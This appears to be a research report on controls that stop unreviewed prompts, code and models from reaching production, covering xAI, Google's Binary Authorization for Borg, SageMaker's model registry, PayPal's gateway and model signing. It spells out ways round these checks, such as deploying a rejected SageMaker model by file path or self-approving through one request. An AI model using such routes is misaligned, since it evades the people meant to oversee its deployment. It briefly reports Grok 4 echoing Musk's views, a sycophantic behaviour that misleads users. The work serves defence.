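Publishing the prompts has sometimes worked as intended. In mid-July 2025 xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk had said and gave an answer in line with it. xAI changed the prompt and posted the edit on GitHub, which let Willison quote the new line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and disregard the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. In September 2026 xAI still listed the collection of prompts on its GitHub page. In July 2026 it had also released the code of its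 coding agent, Grok Build, including the system prompts, but as a single upload without the history of earlier changes.

xAI has published less about who may change a prompt. The *Risk Management Framework* that xAI (2025) issued in August 2025 lists system prompts among its safeguards, because they carry instructions to refuse dangerous requests and not to deceive users. Anyone who can edit the prompt can therefore remove a safeguard. Yet xAI described no review of such edits. It pointed instead to Grok's public presence on X, where it could watch the replies and react.

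In December xAI (2025) replaced that document with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, written to comply with a new California law. The framework added encryption of model weights, role-based access controls, monitoring against unauthorised transfer, and periodic audits of whether staff follow it. These measures mainly address theft of the model, but the February and May edits, as xAI described them, did not involve copying weights.

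The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 comes closer. xAI (2026) now counts insiders among the threats and says it manages access by least privilege, roles and regular reviews. These controls could cover the live prompt, but xAI presents them as protection for its services, personal data and users' content, and doesn't mention prompt changes. It also lists events that may lead to a new evaluation, such as an updated model or a serious incident. A new system prompt is not on the list, though one might qualify if xAI judged that it materially increased the risk.

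None of these three documents establishes whether the check promised in May 2025 exists. xAI may well have built it and kept the details private for security reasons. But xAI could say whether its servers reject an unreviewed prompt, and how many people can override this, without helping an attacker much.

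## Google's deployment check for production software

Google has described its control on production software in much more detail than xAI has described its checks on prompts. The control, Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), is a deploy-time check, which the serving infrastructure runs before starting a job. If the check fails, the job doesn't start. Borg is the system that starts and supervises programs on Google's machines, including those behind Search, Maps and YouTube. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Google launches more than 4 billion containers (packaged programs) a week.

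Google uses BAB to reduce insider risk, the risk that an employee, or an outsider with an employee's stolen credentials, misuses legitimate access. The latest version of its main paper on BAB is from May 2024. A broader paper from June 2026, on how Google protects its production services, adds some detail and qualifies a few of the earlier claims. Google describes its own system in both papers, and neither reports how many deployments BAB blocks or how many times staff override it.

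### One change on its way to production

Suppose an engineer wants to raise a chat service's limit on answer length. By default, Google puts such a change through four steps.

1. **Review.** The engineer edits the code or settings in a central repository, which holds most of Google's source code. At least one other engineer has to approve the change, and so do the owners of the system it affects.
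2. **Build.** A central build system turns the source code into a program that can run. It works in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request builds, and keeps builds from interfering with one another. It also signs a provenance certificate, which records the sources, the other software that went into the build, the build settings and a digest of each resulting file. If somebody alters the program afterwards, it no longer matches the certificate.
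3. **Packaging.** The program goes into a container image, a package holding what it needs to run. A separate job configuration names the image and sets the options with which it will start.
4. **Request.** Somebody asks Borg to run the job under a service identity, the account that the program uses to read data and call other programs. Only the employees responsible for running the service can deploy jobs under its identity.

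When Google imports a new version of an open-source library, its engineers check that the import is appropriate, but often nobody reviews each change the library's developers made the way they would review a change to Google's own code.

### Where the refusal happens

Borg's central controller, Borg Prime, also issues the cryptographic credentials that jobs use to prove their identity to one another. Before issuing them to a new job, it checks with BAB whether the job meets the policy for that service identity. If it doesn't, Borg does not start the job. Google says the check runs even when the person or program making the request is otherwise authorised. An engineer authorised to deploy the chat service therefore still can't deploy a version built on a laptop.

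Programs receive credentials only after passing the check, so it also protects data elsewhere in the system. When a program requests a user's data, Google's storage services check that it has a valid certificate, which implies that it runs on a trusted machine and has passed BAB. An unapproved program started by another route would still need a certificate to read anything from those services.

When Google first described BAB publicly, in December 2019, it called this a move from job identity to code identity. Under job identity, a service that trusts an account also has to trust everyone who can run software under that account. Code identity lets the service trust a particular piece of reviewed code instead, which nobody can change without new approval.

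### Code, configuration and prompts

Every Borg service has to have a policy that defines what may run under its identity. Google sets three requirements by default:

- Code must be auditable, so that investigators can trace the container image back to source code that a person can read. Google keeps that source for at least 18 months, even if the engineer never submitted it to the main repository.
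- Code must be submitted, meaning that the build used a specified location in the repository. Google says submission "generally implies" a code review.
- Configuration must be submitted, so any settings supplied at deployment go through the same review as code.

A service that requires only auditable code can run a program that only one person has seen. Investigators could read the program later, but the policy would not have stopped it from running.

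The requirement for submitted configuration is very important for AI models because, without it, an engineer could start a fully reviewed server program with the safety classifier turned off. The requirement would also cover a system prompt supplied at deployment. If xAI had used such a system for Grok in May 2025, the person who changed the live prompt would have had to start a new job with an unreviewed configuration, and the controller would have rejected the job.

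This works only if the prompt is part of the configuration. Many programs could instead fetch their prompt from a database while running. BAB would then check only the code that fetches the prompt, and anyone who can write to the database could change the prompt without a new deployment. Google's paper doesn't discuss prompts, so a company copying the design would have to decide where to store its prompts and protect that place equally well.

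BAB also depends on the quality of the reviews. Google's *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021) describes a researcher who deliberately submitted changes with security flaws to the Linux operating system. Two-person review caught most but not all of them.

### Who can change the policy

An engineer who can't meet a policy might try to loosen it. At Google, defining or modifying a service's policy is a code change that needs review, so the engineer would need a colleague's approval, and the repository would keep a record. This control is stronger than Microsoft's rule on approved models, which one person could presumably switch off alone. An engineer with a cooperative or careless reviewer could still loosen the policy.

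Google says less about who can alter BAB itself. The 2024 paper mentions only "strict automated requirements and additional manual controls" on the components that enforce it. The 2026 paper adds that Borg uses the highest levels of both BAB and Google's restrictions on staff access, but outsiders can't verify how these controls apply to the people who maintain BAB.

### Checking what is already running

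BAB also repeats its checks after deployment, a process Google calls continuous verification. At least once a day, a program checks jobs that have started and might still be running against their current policies. A job can fail this check because its owners have since tightened the policy, or because somebody used the emergency procedure to deploy it. This partly addresses Saltzer and Schroeder's worry about systems that rely on the result of an old check.

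When a job fails the daily check, BAB notifies the service's owners "so that they can mitigate the risk". Google doesn't say that BAB stops the job, so continuous verification is a control that depends on staff. It works well when the owners have forgotten an old job, but the alert gives no new information to owners who knowingly broke the rules.

### The emergency override

During an outage, engineers may need to run a fix before anyone can review it or build it in the normal way. BAB might also break and block every deployment. Google therefore lets a developer skip the check by setting an emergency flag on the request and writing a justification. BAB logs the job, the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code. It also notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service identity.

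The notice to the security team matters because that team has no stake in getting the service running again. The snapshot lets the team read the code that ran instead of relying on the developer's explanation. But the unreviewed code is running during all of this, so an insider willing to be caught could use the flag to read data before anyone responds. The 2024 paper doesn't mention requiring a second person to approve the flag's use.

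Google now has a stricter rule for its most critical services, such as those that manage identities and access, where even emergency access needs another person's approval. The one exception is a lockout, when staff can't get into the system by the usual means. Engineers can then use special keys that Google stores offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and Google logs a full transcript of the session. Some exception like this is probably unavoidable, because if approval always depended on a working system, nobody might be able to repair that system when it failed.

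Someone with shell access, the ability to type commands directly on a production machine, could alter a running program or steal its credentials without deploying anything, so BAB would have no new job to check. Google says it has removed this access for most staff, who instead work through proxy programs that allow only certain commands and require a second person's approval for risky ones. Meeting Anderson's condition that the check must run on every access depends on these restrictions as much as on BAB.

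### How much of Google's software the check covers

Google's descriptions of BAB's coverage don't quite agree. In 2021 Google called it mandatory for all production workloads. According to the 2024 paper, it applies to all services running on Borg, but a service's policy can turn it off entirely. In 2026 Google said that "the majority" of production workloads run software built and reviewed in the required way, and that some workloads must always run without BAB. Coverage may not have shrunk, since Google may have meant all along that every service needs a policy, even one that checks very little. But the phrase "applies to all services" on its own makes the control sound broader than it is.

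Google lists several ways for a service to avoid the full check. Services without access to sensitive data may have looser policies, and in rare cases a service with such access can get an approved exception. A service can also opt out of blocking at deployment with adequate justification, but the daily verification still applies. The 2026 paper says Google records exceptions with valid business reasons in a risk register. Neither paper says who approves exceptions.

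Google restricts where some of the exempt software can run. It divides workloads into classes, and jobs that neither use BAB nor run inside a sandbox (a restricted environment for untrusted programs) can run only on development machines. Jobs with access to users' data run on other machines. A team that avoids the check therefore can't use the machines where its code could do the most damage. The scheduling software enforces this automatically.

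### From manual checks to automatic ones

Google used BAB to replace some of its compliance paperwork. Its financial reporting systems have to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that in practice requires companies to control who changes those systems. Before BAB, staff verified compliance by hand with the help of another system. BAB automated many of these checks by applying each service's policy, which let the compliance team cover more services. Google doesn't report how many more services the team covered or how much work remained manual. Auditors also have to test an automated control before they can rely on it.

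Most Google teams already shared one repository, review process, build system and deployment system, and they were used to code review. Google says this made BAB easier to adopt. The company still started by asking service owners who saw an immediate benefit to volunteer. It later made the check compulsory, with a named person in each product group responsible for the change. Adoption would be harder at a company whose researchers each launch jobs in their own way.

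According to Google's account of its wider security architecture, a service that adopts BAB starts in an audit-only mode, which logs violations without blocking them. Its owners fix the problems and then switch to enforcement. Lees and Chuvakin say that relying on monitoring revealed existing problems, but the operations team ended up spending more time fixing issues than preventing them. New projects at Google now typically start with enforcement after a brief trial of the rules. Lees and Chuvakin still advise organisations new to such a system to begin with a dry run.

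Lees and Chuvakin discuss both Google's internal system and a similar product for its cloud customers, and it isn't always clear which one a lesson comes from. Guo's *Deploy only what you trust* describes the customer product as a check in Google Kubernetes Engine, a service for running containers, that allows only signed and authorised images to be deployed. An AI company can therefore use a comparable check without building one, but it would still need to set up the reviews and signed builds for the check to verify.

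### SLSA, the public specification

In June 2021 Google proposed a public version of these ideas called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa"). SLSA lets software producers show how they made a program and lets others verify the claim. The current version, 1.2, was announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). SLSA now has two tracks, and a producer can reach different levels on each.

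| Level | Build track | Source track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Provenance exists, but is trivial to forge | Source code is under version control |
| 2 | A hosted build platform signs the provenance | The system preserves the history of changes and records how each came about |
| 3 | A hardened platform isolates builds and keeps the signing key away from them | The system continuously enforces the organisation's own technical rules |
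| 4 | None at present | Two trusted people must agree to every change |

The build track is meant to guard against attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds, in which attackers compromised the build platform so that it added malicious behaviour to each build. Reviewing the source code would not have revealed the problem. According to SLSA, forging the provenance at Build Level 3 requires exploiting a vulnerability that is beyond the abilities of most adversaries.

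The meaning of "SLSA 3" depends on the version of SLSA. The 2021 proposal had a single set of levels, and the highest required two-person review. Version 1.0 dropped the requirements for source code, and version 1.2 brought them back as a separate track. A company can now reach Build Level 3 even if any one of its engineers can change the source code without a second person's review, so an assessor should also ask for the company's source level.

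At SLSA Source Level 4, two-party review applies to the final version of a change, so an engineer can't get approval and then add an unreviewed edit. SLSA allows a permanent exception for "trusted robots", programs that make routine changes, if no single person can alter them. It also requires technical controls to stay on continuously. If an administrator turns a rule off and later turns it on again, the organisation can claim the rule only from the later date. A yearly inspection of the settings could easily miss the gap.

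SLSA's reason for requiring signed evidence applies well beyond ordinary software. According to SLSA, it is almost impossible to set permissions so that only the official pipeline can release anything, and to keep them that way, because people tend to end up on the access lists. Permissions alone are therefore weak evidence that whatever is running came through that pipeline. A signed record lets the server check the item itself, so someone who gets access by mistake still can't pass off an unofficial build.

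SLSA's records do nothing unless somebody inspects them, according to its specification. Each organisation decides what happens when verification fails, so SLSA does not itself block anything. A company that produces perfect provenance and never checks it at deployment has good records for investigators but no infrastructure-enforced control. SLSA also doesn't establish that code is well written or that its producer is honest.

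### The exception for machine learning

Google says human review before deployment is unsuitable for some work, "notably iterative development of machine learning code" and high-frequency data analysis. It uses alternative controls in these cases but does not say what they are.

A researcher may change a training program many times a day, using the result of each run to choose the next change. Waiting for a colleague to review each change would slow the work, and the colleague might learn little from the code, because the experiment is meant to find out what it does. Google made a similar argument in 2026, saying that BAB can slow down the early development of new systems and experiments with no sensitive data. Its example is an experiment on encoding public data.

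At a company that mainly trains AI models, however, this exception could cover much of the most sensitive work. Training jobs write the model's weights, and fine-tuning jobs read existing ones. An experiment that uses only public text may still load confidential weights. Google's policies require BAB for service identities that can access user data "and any other sensitive information", which could include weights, but the paper doesn't say so. An AI developer should name weights explicitly in its policy. Otherwise, its researchers may reasonably conclude that an experiment without user data needs no check.

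Reviewers also learn little about a model from the code that produces it. Maruseac (2024), in slides for a NIST webinar, compares training to building software and a model to the finished program, but notes that data, code, configuration and models are intertwined. Google has said that AI training is often a series of ad hoc steps that are not recorded in any central configuration. If nobody recorded the steps, a deployment check has no record to verify, even when a second engineer has approved every program involved.

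Google's proposed solution is provenance records for models and data. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Hepworth, Olive and colleagues, 2024) explains how Google uses these records to protect its own AI supply chain. SLSA would also allow this, since its definition of an artifact can cover any fixed file. For a model, the training platform could sign a record of the code, datasets, starting weights and settings, along with a digest of the finished weights. The platform would have to produce the record itself, because a researcher with the ability to write it could forge it.

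A company could then let researchers experiment without review but refuse to serve any model that doesn't have both a signed training record, which shows where the model came from, and a safety approval, which shows that somebody judged it fit for release.

This arrangement would keep unreviewed experiments out of production, but it would not stop someone from stealing the weights. A researcher who can run unreviewed code on the weights can write a program that copies them elsewhere without deploying anything. To prevent this, the company would have to limit which weights each experiment can read and where it can send data.

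## Approval in a model registry

A server can refuse unapproved models only if it can look up their approval, and a model registry is the obvious place to store it. Amazon SageMaker, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) machine learning service, includes a registry with an approval status for every model version. AWS documents the permissions and request formats in detail, so outsiders can work out what the status prevents and what it only records.

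### From registration to deployment

In SageMaker, a team puts the versions of a model in a group. Each version has a record that gives the location of the model file in Amazon's S3 storage and the program that will run it. The record also holds an approval status, which can be PendingManualApproval, Approved or Rejected.

Typically, an engineer registers a new model version with the status PendingManualApproval. A colleague looks at the test results and changes the status to Approved, from a menu or with one command. According to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*, this change can start an automated deployment. If the team uses one of AWS's project templates, approving a version deploys it, and changing its status from Approved to Rejected deploys the latest version that is still approved.

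With these templates, a reviewer can release or withdraw a model without access to the servers. Permission to edit the status is therefore as sensitive as permission to deploy.

Despite the word "manual", AWS suggests that teams can have a program set the approval status from a test score. "Approved" then means that the model passed a threshold, and anyone who can edit the test can approve a model. The person registering a version in SageMaker can also set its first status to "Approved".

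### Whether a missing approval stops a deployment

AWS's *CreateModelPackage* states that a model package in a group must have the status Approved "to deploy the model". Packages outside a group have no approval status, so the rule doesn't apply to them. *CreateModelPackage* doesn't specify when SageMaker checks the status. If SageMaker checks only when someone first creates a model from the package, that model might still be deployable after a reviewer withdraws approval.

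There is a bigger gap, because an engineer can deploy a model file without mentioning the registry:

1. The engineer sends a CreateModel request, which names the program that will run the model and the location of the model file. In AWS's *ContainerDefinition*, the field for a registry package is optional, and the engineer can give a storage path instead.
2. The engineer creates an endpoint configuration, which names the model and the machines to run it on.
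3. The engineer creates the endpoint, the address to which users' requests go, and SageMaker starts the model.

Besides permission to make these requests, the engineer needs permission to pass SageMaker a role that can read the file, according to AWS's *CreateModel*. SageMaker uses that role to fetch the file, so the engineer may not need their own permission to read it.

An engineer with these permissions can serve a rejected version by using its file path directly, so the approval status does not prevent that engineer from deploying it. The status still stops people from deploying the wrong version by accident, which is probably more common than deliberate bypass.

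AWS offers no simple setting to close this route. Its permission policies can allow or deny a request based on certain properties, called condition keys. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker* lists the keys for each action. The keys for CreateModel cover properties such as network settings, but none covers the approval status or whether the model came from the registry, so an administrator can't use them to limit CreateModel to approved versions.

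The administrator can instead remove the CreateModel permission from people and give it only to the deployment pipeline, which checks for approval first. The administrator can also restrict storage so that the only role anyone can pass to SageMaker can read only from a folder of released models, and only the pipeline can write to that folder. SageMaker then cannot load an unapproved file.

Many teams may start with permissions that let one person build, approve and release a model, and also skip the registry. AWS provides a ready-made policy, AmazonSageMakerModelRegistryFullAccess, which administrators can attach to the role under which users work. It allows that role to register a version, change its status, create a model and create an endpoint, with no condition on stage or status.

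### Amazon's sample policies

SageMaker also has a more detailed way to track a version, which AWS calls its lifecycle. A version has a stage, such as Development or Production, and a stage status, such as PendingApproval or Approved. Administrators can limit which combinations each role may set. AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples* gives policies for three roles:

| Role | Stage and stage status it may set, according to the text | Stage names in the sample code |
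| --- | --- | --- |
| Data scientist | Development: Approved; QA: PendingApproval | "Staging" in place of "QA" |
| Quality specialist | QA: Approved or Rejected; Production: PendingApproval | "Staging" in place of "QA" |
| Lead engineer | Production: Approved or Rejected; Development: PendingApproval | As in the text |

Under separation of duties, the data scientist finishes a version and submits it for quality assurance (QA). The QA specialist tests it, records the result and requests its release to production. The lead engineer then approves or rejects the request. If the data scientist tries to mark the version as approved for production, AWS blocks the change because nothing in the scientist's policy allows it.

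The three sample policies need correcting before they will work. As printed, none specifies whether it allows or denies the action, two lack commas, and one has a misplaced colon. An engineer would notice these errors quickly because AWS would not accept the policies.

The wrong stage name is easier to miss. Suppose an engineer fixes the syntax but keeps the name "Staging", while the team uses "QA", one of AWS's ready-made stages. When the scientist submits a version for QA, AWS denies the request. The specialist can't record a QA result either. This error doesn't give anyone access they shouldn't have, but a frustrated administrator might fix it by granting everyone broader access.

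The error could also go unnoticed. AWS lets a role do anything that any of its policies allows, unless an explicit "Deny" blocks it. If the scientist's role already has the full-access policy, adding the sample policy restricts nothing. The QA request would succeed, but so would a request to approve the version for production.

Another weakness is that the samples check the stage a person requests but not the version's current stage. The specialist could send a version straight from Development to Production: PendingApproval without marking it as tested, and the lead engineer could approve it. AWS has separate condition keys for a version's current stage and stage status that would prevent this, but the samples don't use them.

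### Two fields that can both be "Approved"

The lifecycle stage and the approval status are separate fields, and the project templates respond to the approval status. In AWS's *Update a model package stage and status example (boto3)*, a role is allowed to set the Development stage to "Approved". This presumably means development is finished, but setting the approval status to "Approved" can release a model to users.

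Limiting the lifecycle doesn't appear to limit the approval status. AWS's *UpdateModelPackage* describes one request that can change either field or both. The sample policy lets the data scientist send this request if it sets a permitted stage combination, and doesn't check the approval status. The scientist could therefore set the lifecycle to Development: Approved, a permitted combination, and the approval status to Approved in the same request. With a project template in place, this would release the model without the specialist or the lead engineer.

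This conclusion comes from reading AWS's definitions of the requests and conditions, so a team should confirm it with a harmless model. If it is right, a team could copy Amazon's three roles carefully and its data scientists could still deploy models.

AWS does have a condition key for the approval status. An administrator could add this statement to the policies of the data scientist and the quality specialist:

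```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "sagemaker:CreateModelPackage",
    "sagemaker:UpdateModelPackage"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "sagemaker:ModelApprovalStatus": ["Approved", "Rejected"]
    }
  }
}
```

The restriction covers registration as well as updates, because otherwise the scientist could register a version with its status already set to Approved. It also covers the Rejected status because, under the templates, rejecting the live version makes the pipeline deploy an older one.

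### A corrected version of the three roles

A safer arrangement keeps Amazon's three roles but gives the deployment itself to a program:

| Role | May do | Denied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data scientist | Register a version as PendingManualApproval; submit it from Development to QA | Setting the approval status to Approved or Rejected; creating models or endpoints |
| Quality specialist | Record a result for a version waiting in QA; send a version that passed to Production: PendingApproval | Registering versions; changing the approval status; creating models or endpoints |
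| Lead engineer | Approve or reject a version waiting in Production, setting both fields together | Registering versions; approving a version at any other stage; creating models or endpoints |
| Deployment pipeline (a program) | Create models and endpoints from approved versions | Registering versions; changing any stage or status |

The data scientist would now need help from both colleagues to release an untested model. The lead engineer can't release one alone either, because AWS blocks the approval unless the version is already waiting in Production, and only the specialist can put it there.

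These policies compare roles, not individuals, so the administrator has to make sure nobody can take on both the scientist's and the lead engineer's roles.

An approver might also be able to change the model itself, not just its status. An UpdateModelPackage request can contain a new file location and a new program, and AWS lists no condition key for these fields. SageMaker may block such edits in some other way, but AWS doesn't describe one. A person who can overwrite the stored file could change the model without using the registry. Signature checks address both problems by tying the approval to one exact file.

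The pipeline now holds the most dangerous permissions, and anyone who can edit its code could remove the approval check. Changes to that code and to the policies need a second person's review.

### How the registry knows who is asking

All of this depends on AWS identifying the role behind each request. A person usually signs in through the company's login system and takes on a role, for which AWS issues temporary credentials. A pipeline runs under its own role. AWS checks every request against the permissions of the role that sent it.

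AWS reproduces an error message from a failed attempt to create a model from a registry package belonging to another AWS account. The message includes the role used, the action, the package and the reason for the refusal, which was that no policy on the package allowed the action. The model's approval status did not affect the refusal. A company could use this kind of policy to keep its registry in a separate account and decide which other accounts may use it.

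If the data scientist and the lead engineer share one role, AWS can't apply different limits to them, and the three policies above work as a single policy. An administrator can easily cause this by giving a whole team the same role when setting up SageMaker.

A long-lived key causes a similar problem. If the pipeline uses a key that somebody pasted into its settings two years ago, anyone who can read those settings can copy the key and deploy models as the pipeline. The log will show the pipeline's name rather than the person's. Removing an employee from the lead engineer role also won't cancel a copy of the key on their laptop. Temporary credentials limit the damage because a stolen copy soon stops working.

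Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at PayPal, the payments company where they work, in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*. When each application connected directly to AI vendors, long-lived vendor keys spread, and PayPal had no central place to limit, replace or revoke them. It also had no reliable way to link a call to the person who had authorised it.

PayPal has a service that gives internal platforms short-lived, signed tokens when they act for a user. The user first signs in through the company's login system. The token names both the user and the platform, and it can't outlast the login it is based on. The platform can't choose which user the token names. A registry could use the same design when a program records an approval on a reviewer's behalf, so that the record names the reviewer.

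Permission to pass a role to SageMaker can also undermine the three roles. The full-access policy lets a user pass any role in the account that SageMaker is allowed to use. If a data scientist with this permission can also start processing jobs, the scientist could run one under the lead engineer's role and have its code approve the model. The scientist's own policy would still look correct. Administrators should therefore list the roles that each person may pass.

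MLflow, an open-source alternative to SageMaker's registry, leaves more of the access control to the customer. Barking Iguana's *Governed Model Promotion on SageMaker* points out that a team running its own MLflow server also has to connect it to a login system. Before relying on an approval stored there, the team should check whether its version, as configured, accepts requests without a login or lets new users change other people's models. If it does either, an "approved" status is weak evidence that an authorized person approved the model.

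AWS also hosts MLflow for its customers. It lists a single permission for calling a hosted MLflow app, with no condition keys. That permission can control who can call the app, but by itself it can't limit one person to registering models and another to approving them. A team would need finer control inside MLflow for that.

### A gateway that serves only enabled models

SageMaker's approval rule applies when somebody deploys a model, while PayPal checks each time somebody uses one. PayPal's employees and applications reach AI models through a gateway, a server that receives every request and either passes it on or rejects it. As of September 2026, the gateway handled requests from more than 12,000 developers to over 100 models, some from outside vendors and some on PayPal's own machines.

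When a request arrives, the gateway goes through these steps:

1. It checks the caller's internal credential.
2. It reads the name of the requested model and looks it up in the gateway's own registry.
3. It checks whether this caller may use this model.
4. It obtains the credential that the model's provider requires, and forwards the request.

A new model starts as "staged", and the gateway doesn't serve it until an administrator adds an enabled deployment. The administrator can then open it to a short list of named people before making it generally available. Someone who requests a model they aren't allowed to use gets the same "not found" error as someone who mistypes a name, so the error doesn't reveal that a restricted model exists.

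Requests to a model go through the gateway's registry, whereas a SageMaker user can deploy a model file without using SageMaker's registry. Callers at PayPal never receive the vendors' keys, so they can't use the gateway's credentials to contact a vendor directly. Google's deployment check similarly withholds credentials.

If the gateway's access check breaks down, the gateway rejects the request. Sasidharan and colleagues argue that an access rule which silently stops working during an outage "is not a rule". They designed monitoring differently, so a fault in the usage statistics doesn't interrupt the service. In their test against a simulated model, the gateway added a median delay of 4 milliseconds, and 11 milliseconds or less in 99 per cent of cases. The test didn't include processing answers or some optional features, so the real delay may be longer.

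A team could still bypass the gateway by opening its own account with a vendor, unless PayPal's network blocks the connection. The paper doesn't describe such a block. A model could also remain available after an administrator withdraws it, because a gateway server that fails to load new rules keeps using the last valid set, which might still allow the model.

The gateway also identifies a model by name. PayPal can't inspect the weights of a vendor's model, so it depends on the vendor to say when the model behind the name has changed.

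PayPal's rule against approving one's own request covers only changes to spending limits that administrators of a business unit propose. For enabling a model, the paper describes checks on the data and a log of every step but doesn't mention a second person's approval, so a single platform administrator could perhaps make a model available to the whole company.

The authors acknowledge that a central gateway concentrates risk, because it can obtain credentials for every provider and an attacker who took control of it could reach all of them. They are describing their own system, and they don't report how many requests it refused for unapproved models.

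A company that uses SageMaker could combine the two designs by configuring its network so that only the gateway can reach SageMaker endpoints. An engineer could still serve a rejected file from storage, but no customer could use the running model. The engineer could experiment with it if the network allowed that.

In *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises*, Salapa (2026), a consultant, proposes that the deployment pipeline automatically register every AI agent as it ships. This would give a company a complete list of the agents deployed through the pipeline, which it may not get if engineers have to remember to register them. But these entries would show only that an agent was deployed. To block unapproved agents, the pipeline would also have to check for an approval that someone had already recorded.

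### Compliance checks kept apart from deployment

In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations apply principles such as fairness, safety and accountability when they build and run machine learning systems. They concluded that models that break the rules or lack sufficient checks may still reach production if compliance checks are separate from deployment. The SageMaker storage route is an example of this problem.

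Several studies therefore put the check inside the pipeline. Butt and colleagues propose software that tests the evidence at each step from data preparation to operation and blocks the model if anything required is missing. Another proposal requires a person's approval for high-risk models and gives low-risk ones a shorter process. That could help the overloaded reviewer who approves forty releases a week, as long as the person who wants the release doesn't also choose the risk level.

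The review is better evidence that researchers favour this design than that it works. Nirujan and colleagues found that many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but few tested them over a long period in production. They also don't say how often an unapproved model gets through when the checks are separate, or how much combining the checks reduces this.

Their choice of studies also involved a lot of judgment. Two authors screened the papers, and at the full-text stage their agreement was only 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion, but another team could reasonably have chosen a different set.

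One of the larger studies in the review suggests why registries often only list models and don't control their deployment. Zampetti and colleagues looked at 53,925 open-source projects and found that developers adopted simple experiment-tracking tools much more than tools for managing the whole pipeline or checking models after deployment. According to the review, developers readily adopt tools that help them immediately and resist those that make them rebuild their pipeline. A registry is immediately useful as a list of versions, but making it block deployments means taking permissions away from people who may see no benefit until it stops a bad release.

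## Signed models and checks before a model loads

Someone who can overwrite a model file in SageMaker's storage can replace an approved model's weights while the approval stays in place. A digital signature reveals the swap because it no longer matches once the file changes. This helps only if a program checks the signature before the model loads.

### How to sign a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that develops security tools for open-source software, has a standard format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it, one signature can cover everything that makes up a model. The signing program works roughly like this:

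1. It computes a digest of each file, including the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer (which splits text into the units that the model reads).
2. It lists the files and their digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.

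To verify the model, a program recomputes the digests, compares them with the manifest and checks its signature. Because the manifest covers all the files together, nobody can pair the signed weights with a different configuration file. A system prompt gets this protection only if it is one of the signed files.

Whoever verifies a signature also needs to know whose key made it. The simplest way is for the publisher to hand out its public key in advance, but then it has to guard the private key for as long as anyone relies on the public one. Alternatively, a certificate authority, which can be the company's own, issues a certificate stating who owns the key.

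Sigstore, a set of free signing tools, removes the need to keep a key. A person logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account, or a training program presents its own identity. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to the signature and lasts only long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. Google (2025) recommends this as the default, arguing that the average developer wouldn't want to manage keys and replace stolen ones.

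Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a public log, so users can still verify the model after the certificate has expired. An insider with access to the company's signing identity can still sign a model, and the company will find out only if somebody watches the log for unexpected signatures. Sigstore's claim that the log helps with monitoring, so that a rogue insider can't release models as if the company had signed them, is therefore a little too strong.

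### What verification catches

| What happened | Result of verification |
| --- | --- |
| Someone changed one number in the weights | Fails, because the digest differs |
| Someone added a file to the model's folder | Fails, unless the user has chosen to ignore unsigned files |
| An outsider altered the model and signed it again | Fails, if the user specified whose signature to accept |
| Someone tampered with the weights before the publisher signed them | Passes |
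| The right person signed a harmful model | Passes |
| Someone substituted an older model with the same signer | Passes, unless the check also specifies the version |

Anyone with an account can use Sigstore to sign anything, so a valid signature alone means very little. The user has to specify which identity to expect.

Version 1.1.0 of OpenSSF's signing software added an option to ignore unsigned files, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. This is convenient when a folder contains stray notes, but with the option on, an attacker could add a code file that the model's loading program runs, and the signature check would still pass.

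The software can also be wrong. Version 1.0.1 fixed a bug that made the command-line tool print a message that verification had passed after it had failed, and report success to the program that had called it. A deployment pipeline that relied on that report would have accepted a tampered model. Testing with only good models would not have revealed the bug, because those passed anyway.

### An authentic model and an approved one

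A model is authentic if it comes from its stated signer and nobody has altered it since it was signed. It is approved if someone with the authority to release it has judged it fit for use. An ordinary publisher's signature shows only that the model is authentic.

HiddenLayer, a security company that sells protection for AI models and helped lead the signing project, advises customers to scan even signed models for malicious code. Signing reveals tampering in transit, but HiddenLayer cites the SolarWinds attack, in which SolarWinds itself signed the malicious updates.

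Scanning has limits too. OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast with the working group's lead Mihai Maruseac, warns that nobody can find malware in a model just by looking at its weights. Malware scans also can't detect whether a company's own model gives dangerous advice.

A company can still use signatures to enforce approval if it controls who may sign. Suppose the training platform signs every model it produces, and a separate release program signs a model only after a safety reviewer has approved that exact set of files. If the production servers accept only the release program's signature, they won't load an unapproved model, even one with a valid signature from the training platform. The release program needs the same protection as SageMaker's approval status, since anyone who can make it sign can release a model.

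A model's signature still passes verification after a reviewer withdraws approval. To block that model, the servers also need a list of withdrawn models or a rule that names the version they may run.

### Who signs models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. In April 2025, OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, recommended signing models during training and checking the signature at every use, including when someone uploads a model, deploys it or builds another model from it.

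NVIDIA signs later than that, just before publication, so its signature can't be used to detect tampering between training and signing. The signed models shown in its announcement include Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature confirms that users have the copy NVIDIA published, but they would need Meta's signature to prove that the weights came from Meta.

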